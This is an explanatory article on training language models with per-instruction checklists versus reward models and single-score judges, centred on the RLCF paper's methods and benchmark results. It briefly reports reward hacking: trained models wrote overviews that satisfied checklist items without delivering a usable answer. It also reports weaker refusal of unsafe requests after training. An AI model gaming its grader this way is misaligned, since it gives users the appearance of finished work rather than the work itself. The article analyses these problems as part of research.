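# Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback compared with reward models

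## How judgments of answers become a training signal

A chat model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. In a further stage, usually called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something grades them, and the training procedure makes the better-graded answers more likely. The quality of the grades limits how well this stage can work. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback grades each answer against a list of yes/no requirements specific to the instruction. The more established practice takes grades from a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences between answers, or from a second language model that gives each answer one overall grade.

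*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word CUSTOMER and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Suppose a model gives two answers to this request. Answer A has ten reviews that meet every condition but no summary. Answer B has a good two-sentence summary, but six of its reviews are positive and one review is two sentences long. Neither answer meets all the requirements, but training still requires a judgment of which is better.

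### Three ways to decide

A scalar reward model takes an instruction and an answer and outputs a single number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built one for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they had hired labelers rank between four and nine answers, which yielded up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They then took a 6-billion-parameter language model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a score.

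What connects scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with x for the instruction, y₁ and y₂ for two answers and r for the reward:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores one point above answer B, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 73%; at two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. Because this formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change its value, so a score of 25 on one prompt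 cannot be compared with a score of 8 on another.

For the hotel reviews, the reward model's score depends on what labelers happened to value in thousands of other comparisons, and it comes without a reason. Disagreement among labelers also limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside that group with 69.6% accuracy.

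A single-score judge is an ordinary language model prompted to give an overall grade or verdict, so it needs no preference data. Its drawback, according to Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, is that it must determine for itself which aspects of the answer to consider. It might not count the positive reviews, for example.

With a checklist, that choice comes before the grading. Qin and colleagues split the hotel instruction into eight questions: does the text include hotel reviews, are there exactly ten from ten customers, is each one sentence long, and so on. An item judge, again a prompted language model, answers each question, and for something like the CUSTOMER prefix a short verifier program can do the job exactly. The simplest score is the share of items met. Where the items carry weights, as in RLCF (the method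 of Viswanathan and colleagues), it is a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the result on item i and wᵢ its importance.

Answer B meets six of the eight checklist items and answer A meets five, so B wins. But three of the items concern the summary, and A fails all three because of a single omission. If those three were merged into one item, A would win, meeting five of six to B's four. A checklist therefore makes the basis of the decision visible, but it also moves part of the judgment into writing the items, where an arbitrary choice can still change which answer wins.

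Evidence is mixed on whether checklist items make grading more reliable. Qin and colleagues had three language-processing experts score answers from 1 to 5 and then, separately, answer the yes/no questions. The experts agreed with each other more on the questions than on the overall scores, particularly for harder instructions. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports a 2026 study by Zhang in which judges who gave one verdict using a detailed list of criteria did better than item-by-item judges on tasks where completeness mattered most. Splitting the judgment apparently made large omissions harder to notice.

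The survey uses "rubric" as the general term for a structured set of explicit criteria. A rubric may be analytic, with a separate score for each of several qualities, or atomic, with a list of yes/no propositions. A checklist is an atomic rubric for a single instruction. Many researchers call this a "rubric" too, often when the items have weights.

### From a verdict to a changed model

The simpler way to use these verdicts is offline. Before training starts, the model writes two answers per instruction, and the grader labels one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model then learns from this fixed set of pairs. The standard algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues.

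DPO starts from the usual goal of training with a reward model: earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model, π_ref. A constant β sets the price of drift. For any reward r, the model that best meets this goal writes answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

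and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, the last term cancels. The separate reward model is then unnecessary. The loss becomes

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

which is the reward model's loss again, with the reward replaced by a measure of how much likelier the answer has become since training began. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

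DPO uses only the preference label from each judgment, so a win by six checklist items to five trains the model in the same way as a win by eight to none. A finer score can help only by changing which answer is preferred, or by helping the experimenter choose which pairs to keep.

Online training grades fresh answers as the model changes. Its most common form in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the current model writes a group of answers, and the grader scores them all. Each answer's advantage is its score compared with the group:

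advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives that advantage, which makes the token more likely if positive and less likely if negative. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the reference model limit how much the model changes. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the one in training, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it usually needs many more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 samples per prompt.

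Suppose the model writes four versions of the hotel reviews, which meet five, six, six and seven of the eight items. The mean is six, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If only a perfect answer were rewarded, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from this prompt. Partial credit, which rewards an answer for meeting some of the items, avoids this problem. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. Scores of two, five, five and eight would give the same advantages, so when the answers are nearly equal, one mistaken item verdict can push the model as hard as a real difference in quality.

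*DeepSeekMath* also compares online and offline sampling, using a simpler method that finetunes a model on its correct answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, the two versions scored about the same early in training, but the online version later scored clearly higher, probably because the model moves away from the one that wrote the offline samples. However, online training requires the grader to score every new answer as training proceeds, and it gives the model continual chances to find answers that the grader overrates, which is known as reward hacking.

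### The tests, and who marks them

Four benchmarks measure whether a model follows constraints, and programs score two of them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Accuracy can be measured per instruction or per prompt, and a prompt counts as correct only if the answer follows every instruction in it. "Strict" accuracy checks the answer as written, while "loose" accuracy also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes its first line, last line or bold and italic marks.

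*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reported that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, and argued that most models had overfitted to its 25 kinds of constraint. The paper introduced a replacement, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint. Python functions again grade the answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

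InFoBench, the source of the hotel example, has 500 instructions and 2,250 expert-written yes/no questions. GPT-4 answers the questions, and the score is the share answered "yes". *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions that start from a plain request and add one constraint at a time, up to five. Rules grade the closed tasks, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones. The soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints met, and the hard satisfaction rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint. These rates can differ widely. At the five-constraint level, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Viswanathan and colleagues started from, met 79.0% of constraints but met all five in only 54.4% of answers.

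Scores on these judge-marked tests are hard to compare between papers because the judges differ. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to grade FollowBench, while Jiang and colleagues used a GPT-4 preview. The tests may also favour models trained with checklists, because a language model grades InFoBench and much of FollowBench one constraint at a time, much as a judge grades checklist items during training. IFEval and IFBench don't use a language model for grading.

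For general chat, a judge model usually compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval does this on 805 instructions with a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, and reports a win rate. The judge tends to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), one model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed instead of concise answers. The paper's corrected version uses a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), uses 500 difficult prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Its judge rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, once in each order.

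*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines elements of both approaches. It contains 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of five to ten questions. GPT-4 Turbo reads the checklist but gives one overall judgment, either a score from 1 to 10 for a single answer or a verdict on a pair of answers.

A model can get better at following constraints while getting worse at chat, so a comparison needs to test both. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with constraint-checking programs as the reward, its scores on two constraint-following benchmarks rose, from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

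RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, where the better one is already known, in categories that include chat, safety and reasoning. Its results don't show how good a language model trained with that reward model would be.

### From fixed principles to a list for each instruction

Early AI feedback used the same criteria for every task. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a set of principles and a language model judged answers by them. UltraFeedback (2023) had a model rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Both are more explicit than a single overall score, but neither checks requirements specific to one task, such as whether five of the hotel reviews are negative. The survey by Chen and colleagues argues against scalar rewards by citing a mathematical result from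 Gupta and colleagues, which shows that for any finite, fixed set of criteria there is some true reward function that the set fails to capture. This result applies equally to fixed rubrics, and so supports using criteria that change with the task.

Researchers used the requirements of each instruction to evaluate answers before they used them to train models. FollowBench and InFoBench scored answers against these requirements, using material that people had written or vetted. In 2024 Cook and colleagues introduced TICK and showed that a language model could write the checklist and use the results to revise its answers. Human graders also agreed with each other more when they had the checklists. In July 2025 two papers based rewards on such criteria. Pyatkin and colleagues used only constraints that code can check, while Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for ordinary user requests,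 including requirements that only a judge can assess.

The open question was then which signal produces the better model, on which kinds of task, and how much grading each signal requires.

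## How reinforcement learning from checklist feedback works

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, gave the first detailed account of reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). The method is meant to grade answers to any instruction without human labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, writes a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. A model about a tenth of its size writes two answers to each request, the large model grades both against the checklist, and the small model trains on the resulting preferences.

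### What goes on a checklist

The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns, and otherwise left the requests as they were. Several earlier projects wrote artificial instructions with many constraints, hoping that models trained on them would learn to follow hard instructions in general. RLCF's training requests are much more ordinary, such as translating a greeting into Spanish or writing a sentence with the word "dense".

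The checklist for the second request has two items: the text contains the word "dense" (weight 100), and it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). The checklist for a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service has five items. The answer should explain the effect (100), flow logically (90), cover several ways the disorder matters (80), contain nothing irrelevant (75) and be concise (75).

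The paper defines an answer as acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" on every checklist item. A missing item lets bad answers pass, and an item the user never asked for makes good answers fail, so Viswanathan and colleagues want checklists to be comprehensive and "natural", meaning that each item follows from the instruction. To make grading easier, they also want each item to be objective and atomic, covering a single aspect of quality. Their reason is earlier evidence that mistakenly rewarding a bad answer often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one.

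These aims conflict. The item "Is the text concise?" covers something the fire-service reader probably cares about, but two graders could easily disagree on it. A checklist with only objective items would miss much of what makes that answer good.

### Writing the list from failures

The simplest way to get a checklist is to show a language model the instruction and ask for one, as Cook and colleagues did for TICK. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the direct method. They worried that its checklists would mostly repeat parts of the instruction, so they designed an alternative that starts from answers to the instruction.

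In the candidate-based method, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, and their different sizes produce answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads the answers, writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The method treats anything whose absence makes an answer fail as a requirement, and it assumes that failures are easier to list with some bad answers to look at. For example, if the instruction asks for a sentence containing "dense", a very small model might write one that makes no sense, which would suggest an item on coherence even though the instruction never mentions it.

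To compare the two methods, the researchers wrote both kinds of checklist for the 500 instructions in InFoBench. GPT-4o rated all the checklists without knowing which method had produced each one, and the researchers themselves rated those for 50 instructions from the easier half. The candidate-based checklists scored higher overall in both evaluations, by 56% to 38% among the researchers and by 51.2% to 40.6% with GPT-4o, with the rest presumably ties. The researchers' margin amounts to 28 checklists against 19, a difference that chance could easily produce.

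The researchers' and GPT-4o's ratings of specific qualities agree less well than the paper suggests. The researchers found the largest difference in atomicity, where they gave candidate-based checklists 90 and direct ones 68, but GPT-4o gave both kinds about 99. The researchers rated candidate-based checklists more comprehensive than direct ones (82.0 against 74.0), while GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive (64.8 against 69.2). Both rated direct checklists slightly more natural and candidate-based ones slightly more objective.

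Better evidence comes from training a model on each kind of checklist and testing the results:

| Model | IFEval, strict (per prompt) | IFEval, loose (per prompt) | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| RLCF with direct checklists | 69.5 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| RLCF with candidate-based checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

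On FollowBench, candidate-based checklists raised the hard satisfaction rate by 3.9 points and direct ones by 1.4. On IFEval, direct checklists made the model worse. The paper reports an IFEval average of 76.9 for that model, but its four scores average 75.8, which makes the gap to the candidate-based model nearly three points. The researchers warn that their models' IFEval scores varied moderately, so small differences in them may be noise.

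On InFoBench, each kind of checklist produced the full six-point gain. The paper's description of candidate-based checklists as "crucial" to making RLCF work is therefore too strong for this benchmark. Direct checklists may have been sufficient because InFoBench's questions split an instruction into its parts in much the same way.

Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences on the other benchmarks. RLCF may depend on detailed, objective checklists. Alternatively, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, the direct checklists may add little, while those drawn from failed answers add something new. Some of the benefit could also come from the weights instead of the checklist items, since the paper describes weights as part of the candidate-based method and doesn't specify whether the direct checklists had them too.

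### The item that every checklist shares

In the first experiments, some models learned to write a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking. For example, an overview of a history course could satisfy checklist items about objectives, assignments and exams by mentioning each one, without containing a usable course. In 2023, Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with a reward model that takes written instructions, and responded by adding three hand-picked instructions in every case.

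As a remedy, the researchers added a universal item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to have a tone that suits the context. This item breaks the paper's own rules because it combines two requirements, neither of them objective. It also comes from the researchers rather than the instruction, so RLCF keeps a small part of the fixed-principles approach it was meant to replace.

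The universal item counts for less on longer checklists. The Spanish translation request has two items of its own, each with a weight of 100, so the universal item makes up a third of the total. For the fire-service question, whose five items have a combined weight of 420, it makes up 19%. An answer that satisfies the other items without being useful therefore loses less on a longer checklist, which also has more of those items to satisfy. The paper does not report how often overviews appeared before the change or how much the item reduced them.

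### Grading two answers

The model being trained writes both answers to each request. The researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely words more likely than usual, but excluded the least likely words. The high temperature helps make the two answers differ, and the model would learn little from two nearly identical answers.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then judges each answer on each item. It receives the instruction, one answer and one item, and returns a number from 0 to 100, even though the items are yes/no questions. The prompt describes five levels, from 100 for an optimal answer to 0 for one that fails, and allows any number in between. Its running example is a request for a vegan meat substitute with an explanation that is both factual and funny. An answer with rich factual detail but no humor should still score 100 on the item about factual detail, because humor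 has its own item.

However, the prompt doesn't keep the items entirely separate. It opens with three general criteria, two of which match the universal item almost word for word, and the instruction to ignore anything the question does not imply comes only later. If the opening criteria affect the judge's scores, a rambling answer could lose points on every item, even those unrelated to rambling.

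A single score from such a judge is noisy, so the researchers sampled 25 scores for each item and took the mean. The mean also shows smaller differences. Two sensible sentences containing "dense" averaged 97.3 and 96.6, but would probably have received the same score if the judge had given each a single round number. This repeated scoring is the slowest part of the pipeline, taking about four days on eight H100 graphics processors.

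Language models are poor at checking some exact properties of text, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, so RLCF adds a verifier program for these items. A language model reads the item and writes a short Python function that returns true or false, but only if the function can check the item exactly. To make the model cautious, the researchers told it that any item it declined would go to a human colleague, a "reliable and cheap expert", and that it should decline about 95% of the time. The colleague was fictional, and the declined items went to the judge model. One example in the prompt is a requirement that a course outline include two mid-term exams and a final. The model should decline this item because the requirement can be worded in many ways. Another example is whether a text contains any Arabic, which a function can check by looking for characters in the Arabic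 ranges of Unicode.

RLCF counts the program's verdict as 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's mean for the item. A failed check therefore caps the item at 50, and a passed check guarantees at least 50. If the program is exact, averaging makes the item score worse because it mixes a certain verdict with an uncertain one, but the programs are not always exact. For the Spanish translation, one answer was a string of garbled fragments from several languages, and it received 100 from the program and 0 from the judge. An earlier system, AutoIF, wrote test cases for its programs and filtered out the bad ones. RLCF uses a simpler procedure, so the judge is its main protection against a faulty program.

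Finally, the item scores go into the weighted average from the previous section. An answer can therefore get most of the points while completely failing an item, even though the paper's definition would count that answer as unacceptable.

### An illustration

The request and scores in this example are invented. A user asks for a short apology to a customer whose parcel came late. The apology must explain the delay and include the word "refund". The checklist has an item for each requirement, plus the universal item.

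| Item | Weight | A: judge | A: program | A: item score | B: judge | B: program | B: item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "refund" | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Explains the delay | 75 | 60 | none | 60 | 20 | none | 20 |
| Universal item | 100 | 80 | none | 80 | 85 | none | 85 |

Answer B promises the customer "your money back" and never uses the required word. The judge misses this and gives it 95, but the program catches it. The totals are:

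A = (100 × 95 + 75 × 60 + 100 × 80) / 275 = 80.0

B = (100 × 47.5 + 75 × 20 + 100 × 85) / 275 = 53.6

Answer A becomes "chosen" and answer B "rejected". Here the program only widens the gap, since A would have won 78.2 to 70.9 on the judge's scores alone. But if B had explained the delay as well as A did, B would have won 81.8 to 78.2 on the judge's scores alone, and the program would have reversed the result, with A winning 80.0 to 64.5.

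The weights also affect the size of the lead. If the item on the delay had a weight of zero, A's lead would shrink from 26 points to about 21. In RLCF, the model that writes the checklist also weights each item by its judged importance, which has no particular connection with how well the item separates one answer from another. An item that both answers meet equally well adds the same amount to both totals, whatever its weight. *Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, proposes discriminative variance weighting, a different way to turn a checklist into a single reward.

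### Which pairs to keep

Before training, RLCF discards 60% of the pairs and keeps those with the largest difference on any one checklist item. In the illustration, the largest difference is 47.5 points, on "refund". This step is meant to remove pairs that are too alike to be informative, and it would probably discard the two "dense" sentences.

Because the filter selects pairs by their difference on a single checklist item, it can keep pairs whose overall scores are nearly tied. This happens when one answer scores much higher on one item and the other answer scores higher by just as much on a second. A point or two elsewhere on the checklist then determines which answer is "chosen", and DPO treats the pair like any other preference.

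Some of RLCF's success may be due to its filter, which selects pairs by checklist item. The reward models in the paper's comparison give only one number per answer, so for them the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in that number. If selecting by item works better, RLCF had an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its grades.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways of filtering the checklist-graded pairs, by the largest difference on one item and by the difference in total score. They trained models on each selection and tested them on FollowBench and InFoBench. When they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference. When they discarded 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks. The main experiment discarded 60%, and the paper reports only slight differences between the filters until the vast majority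 of the data is removed.

The result is good evidence that selecting by item isn't what makes RLCF work. The researchers also conclude from the sharp fall at 90% that training benefits from some "harder" pairs, whose answers are closer in quality. That conclusion is less certain, because discarding 90% of 130,000 pairs leaves about 13,000, a quarter of the roughly 52,000 in the main experiment, and the model might have done worse simply because it had less data. A comparison with 13,000 pairs drawn at random would help separate the two explanations.

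### Reinforcement learning in a loose sense

The researchers used the remaining pairs for DPO training. They made two passes over the pairs in batches of 1,024, which came to only about a hundred updates and took roughly three hours on eight H100s. They trained both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been tuned to follow instructions.

Despite its name, RLCF as tested is offline preference tuning. The researchers call checklist rewards for online methods an exciting direction and leave it to future work. Offline training did not prevent reward hacking, since the overviews appeared even though the model had no chance to try something, see the score and try again. If the judge scores responses with overviews higher in enough of the original pairs, DPO will teach the model to write them.

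In the illustration, DPO uses only the label, so it makes everything in answer A more likely relative to B, including A's faults. The model needs thousands of pairs to learn what the chosen answers have in common.

The other qualification is that RLCF depends on a larger teacher model, which Viswanathan and colleagues list as a limitation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the checklists, sets the weights and judges the answers. Some of the improvement could in principle come from the teacher's knowledge, whatever method passed it on. But the smaller model never sees the teacher's writing. It sees two of its own answers and learns which one the teacher scored higher. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the teacher's answers, most of its benchmark scores fell, so access to a stronger model was not enough by itself. It is unclear how well RLCF would work for a developer's strongest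 model, which would have to write the checklists and grade the answers itself.

The later NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds that RLCF improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct "off-policy", meaning that they learned from answers another model wrote. This makes the method easier to reuse, because a developer can train a new model on pairs that already have grades. The Llama and OLMo results also extend the evidence beyond the Qwen family, which includes the original student, the teacher and the models that wrote the candidate answers.

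### What the researchers have released

In July 2025 the researchers were planning to publish their materials. According to the NeurIPS abstract, they have now released the models, the code and WildChecklists, their dataset of instructions and checklists. Apple took no part in training the released Qwen model or producing its data, according to the model's description page, Carnegie Mellon University's *qwen2.5 rlcf*. The page lists the same benchmark scores as the paper.

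The paper also mentions side effects that the five benchmarks would not reveal. On other tasks, such as mathematical reasoning, the trained model is as good as the original or slightly worse. It refuses safe requests considerably less often, but it also refuses unsafe ones a little less often. The paper gives no figures for either change. Nothing in the pipeline would have prevented the drop in refusals of unsafe requests, because WildChecklists leaves out toxic conversations and the universal checklist item rewards an answer for addressing the request directly.

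## RLCF against reward models and single-score judges

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the claim in their title, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, by changing the grader and keeping most of the pipeline fixed. Each run started from the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used DPO on pairs of the student's own answers to the same WildChat requests.

### The rival graders

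Two of the baselines are reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ("Skywork") has 27 billion parameters and ranked fourth on RewardBench in July 2025. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and ranked 24th, but it had worked well in earlier training experiments. It predicts ratings for several fixed qualities and combines them into one score, using weights that depend on the prompt.

The other two use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same teacher as RLCF, without a checklist. One averages the teacher's 1-to-5 ratings on UltraFeedback's four fixed qualities. The other, a single-score judge, gives each answer an overall grade from 0 to 100, using nearly the same prompt as RLCF's item judge and again averaging 25 samples.

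The researchers also tried distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's answers.

The researchers filtered the pairs using each reward model's own scores, so the students trained on different pairs as well as different labels. They also used a lower minimum learning rate for the UltraFeedback run because it gave a slightly stronger result. The paper mentions no such adjustment for the other baselines, so their training settings may have been better suited to RLCF.

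### Constraint following

The IFEval average in this table covers strict and loose accuracy, each measured per prompt and per instruction.

| Training signal | IFEval, strict (per prompt) | IFEval, loose (per prompt) | IFEval, average | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Distillation | 64.1 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
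| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 70.4 |
| UltraFeedback ratings | 69.1 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 70.1 or 72.6 |
| Single-score judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

RLCF has the best score in every column, but the size of its lead varies widely. It raised strict IFEval accuracy by 0.1 points, which is one more correct answer on a test of 541 prompts, and the loose score by 2.3 points, or about 12 prompts. Every rival lowered the student's average on this benchmark, so RLCF's advantage here is mostly that it avoided a decline.

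The gap between strict and loose accuracy suggests what went wrong with Skywork. Skywork's student lost 4.5 points on the strict measure but gained 0.8 on the loose one, which can disregard opening and closing lines and emphasis marks. The student had probably learned to add introductions, sign-offs or emphasis that broke rules it otherwise followed. RLCF's student shows a milder version of the same change, since the gap between its two scores grew from 2.5 points to 4.7. (The paper prints 76.0 as Skywork's IFEval average, but the four scores average 76.4.)

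The title's claim that checklists are better than reward models is weakest on InFoBench. Although the benchmark's grading resembles a checklist, ArmoRM, a reward model that uses no checklists, raised the student's score by 5.4 points, compared with 6.0 for RLCF. The difference is about 14 questions out of 2,250. Nearly all of the improvement came on the harder half of the benchmark, where the student scored 76.0 before training, 83.1 with ArmoRM and 84.0 with RLCF.

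FollowBench gives the clearest result in RLCF's favour. RLCF raised the student's soft and hard satisfaction rates, while both reward models lowered them. RLCF's largest gain in the hard rate was at the level with five constraints, from 54.4% to 61.8%. At that level, the student trained with Skywork reached 56.5% and the one trained with ArmoRM fell to 49.7%. Training with Skywork also lowered the rate on the easiest level, which has one constraint, from 87.4% to 79.6%.

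The paper's FollowBench hard rates for UltraFeedback are unreliable. The printed average is 72.6, which would be an improvement on the untrained student, but the five level scores beside it average 70.1. The scores for levels three to five are identical to the single-score judge's, probably because of a copying error. They fit the judge's row better, because the judge's average agrees with its level scores, whereas UltraFeedback's soft rate at level three would be 20 points above its hard rate. That gap is 8 to 13 points for the untrained student and the other models trained from it. If UltraFeedback's true scores had typical gaps at all three levels, its average hard rate would be about 70, slightly below the untrained student's. Even at 72.6, UltraFeedback would be 2.7 points behind RLCF.

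### Chat

The chat scores are win rates. Each benchmark also has an adjusted win rate, which controls for length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Training signal | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Distillation | 32.6 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
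| ArmoRM | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback ratings | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Single-score judge | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Here the student trained with the Skywork reward model scores best on all four measures, and it leads RLCF's student by 8.6 points on plain AlpacaEval. Length accounts for some of this lead. When AlpacaEval corrects for length, Skywork's gain over the untrained student shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.3, though that is still the largest gain of any method. On Arena-Hard, the correction increases Skywork's gain from 3.8 points to 7.5, so a preference for long or decorated answers does not fully explain its results.

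RLCF comes second on both Arena-Hard measures. On length-controlled AlpacaEval it gained only 0.9 points, less than Skywork, ArmoRM and the UltraFeedback ratings did.

A plausible reason for the split is that reward models and chat benchmarks measure similar things. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer overall, and in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard a judge picks the better answer overall. Warmth, detail and organisation count in both, even when the user never asked for them. A checklist gives most of its weight to flaws that make an answer fail, so an answer that adequately meets every item can't score much higher.

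The paper's central claim, as Viswanathan and colleagues word it in the abstract, is that RLCF is the only method that improved the student on all five benchmarks, and this is accurate. The title makes a broader claim, which these results support for following constraints, though by a very narrow margin on InFoBench, and contradict for general chat, where training with Skywork gave better results.

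### The same teacher without a checklist

The reward models differ from RLCF's grader in size, training data and design, so comparing RLCF with them cannot show that the checklist caused the difference in results. The single-score judge is a closer match because it uses the same 72-billion-parameter model as RLCF's grader, with almost the same prompt.

Although the grader was large and capable, the model trained with it did worse than the untrained model on every measure in the two tables except style-controlled Arena-Hard. The RLCF-trained model beat the grader-trained model by 8.0 points on InFoBench, 5.0 on FollowBench's hard rate, 3.4 on the IFEval average, 3.6 on Arena-Hard and 7.4 on AlpacaEval.

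Three requests that the researchers selected from the training data suggest why. The single-score judge gave 100 to both the correct and the garbled answer to the Spanish translation request, and to both sentences containing "dense". Each score is a mean of 25 samples, so every sample must have been 100, and taking more would probably not have separated the answers. For the question about dyspraxia in the fire service, the judge gave 100 to the sensible answer and 0 to the one that broke into unrelated Chinese text. The judge can therefore detect a bad answer, but it seems to give too many answers the top score, and when two answers tie, there is no basis for labeling one "chosen".

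Skywork had a different problem on the same examples. It scored the good translation 25.5 and the garbled one 0, but it gave the two "dense" sentences 33.1 and 8.0, although both are sensible and contain the word. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that reward models are too sensitive to wording. Three examples can illustrate this explanation, but they are too few to show how often either problem occurs.

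The UltraFeedback run falls between a single score and a checklist because the teacher grades four qualities separately but uses the same four for every request. The model trained on these grades beat the one trained on a single-score judge's ratings by 3.9 points on InFoBench, 1.8 on Arena-Hard and 4.9 on AlpacaEval, but did slightly worse on IFEval, where the constraints are specific and exact. Grading qualities separately seems to help in general, but using the same qualities for every request seems to do little to help a model follow a specific rule, such as a ban on commas. This interpretation is tentative because the UltraFeedback run also used a coarser rating scale and a different learning rate.

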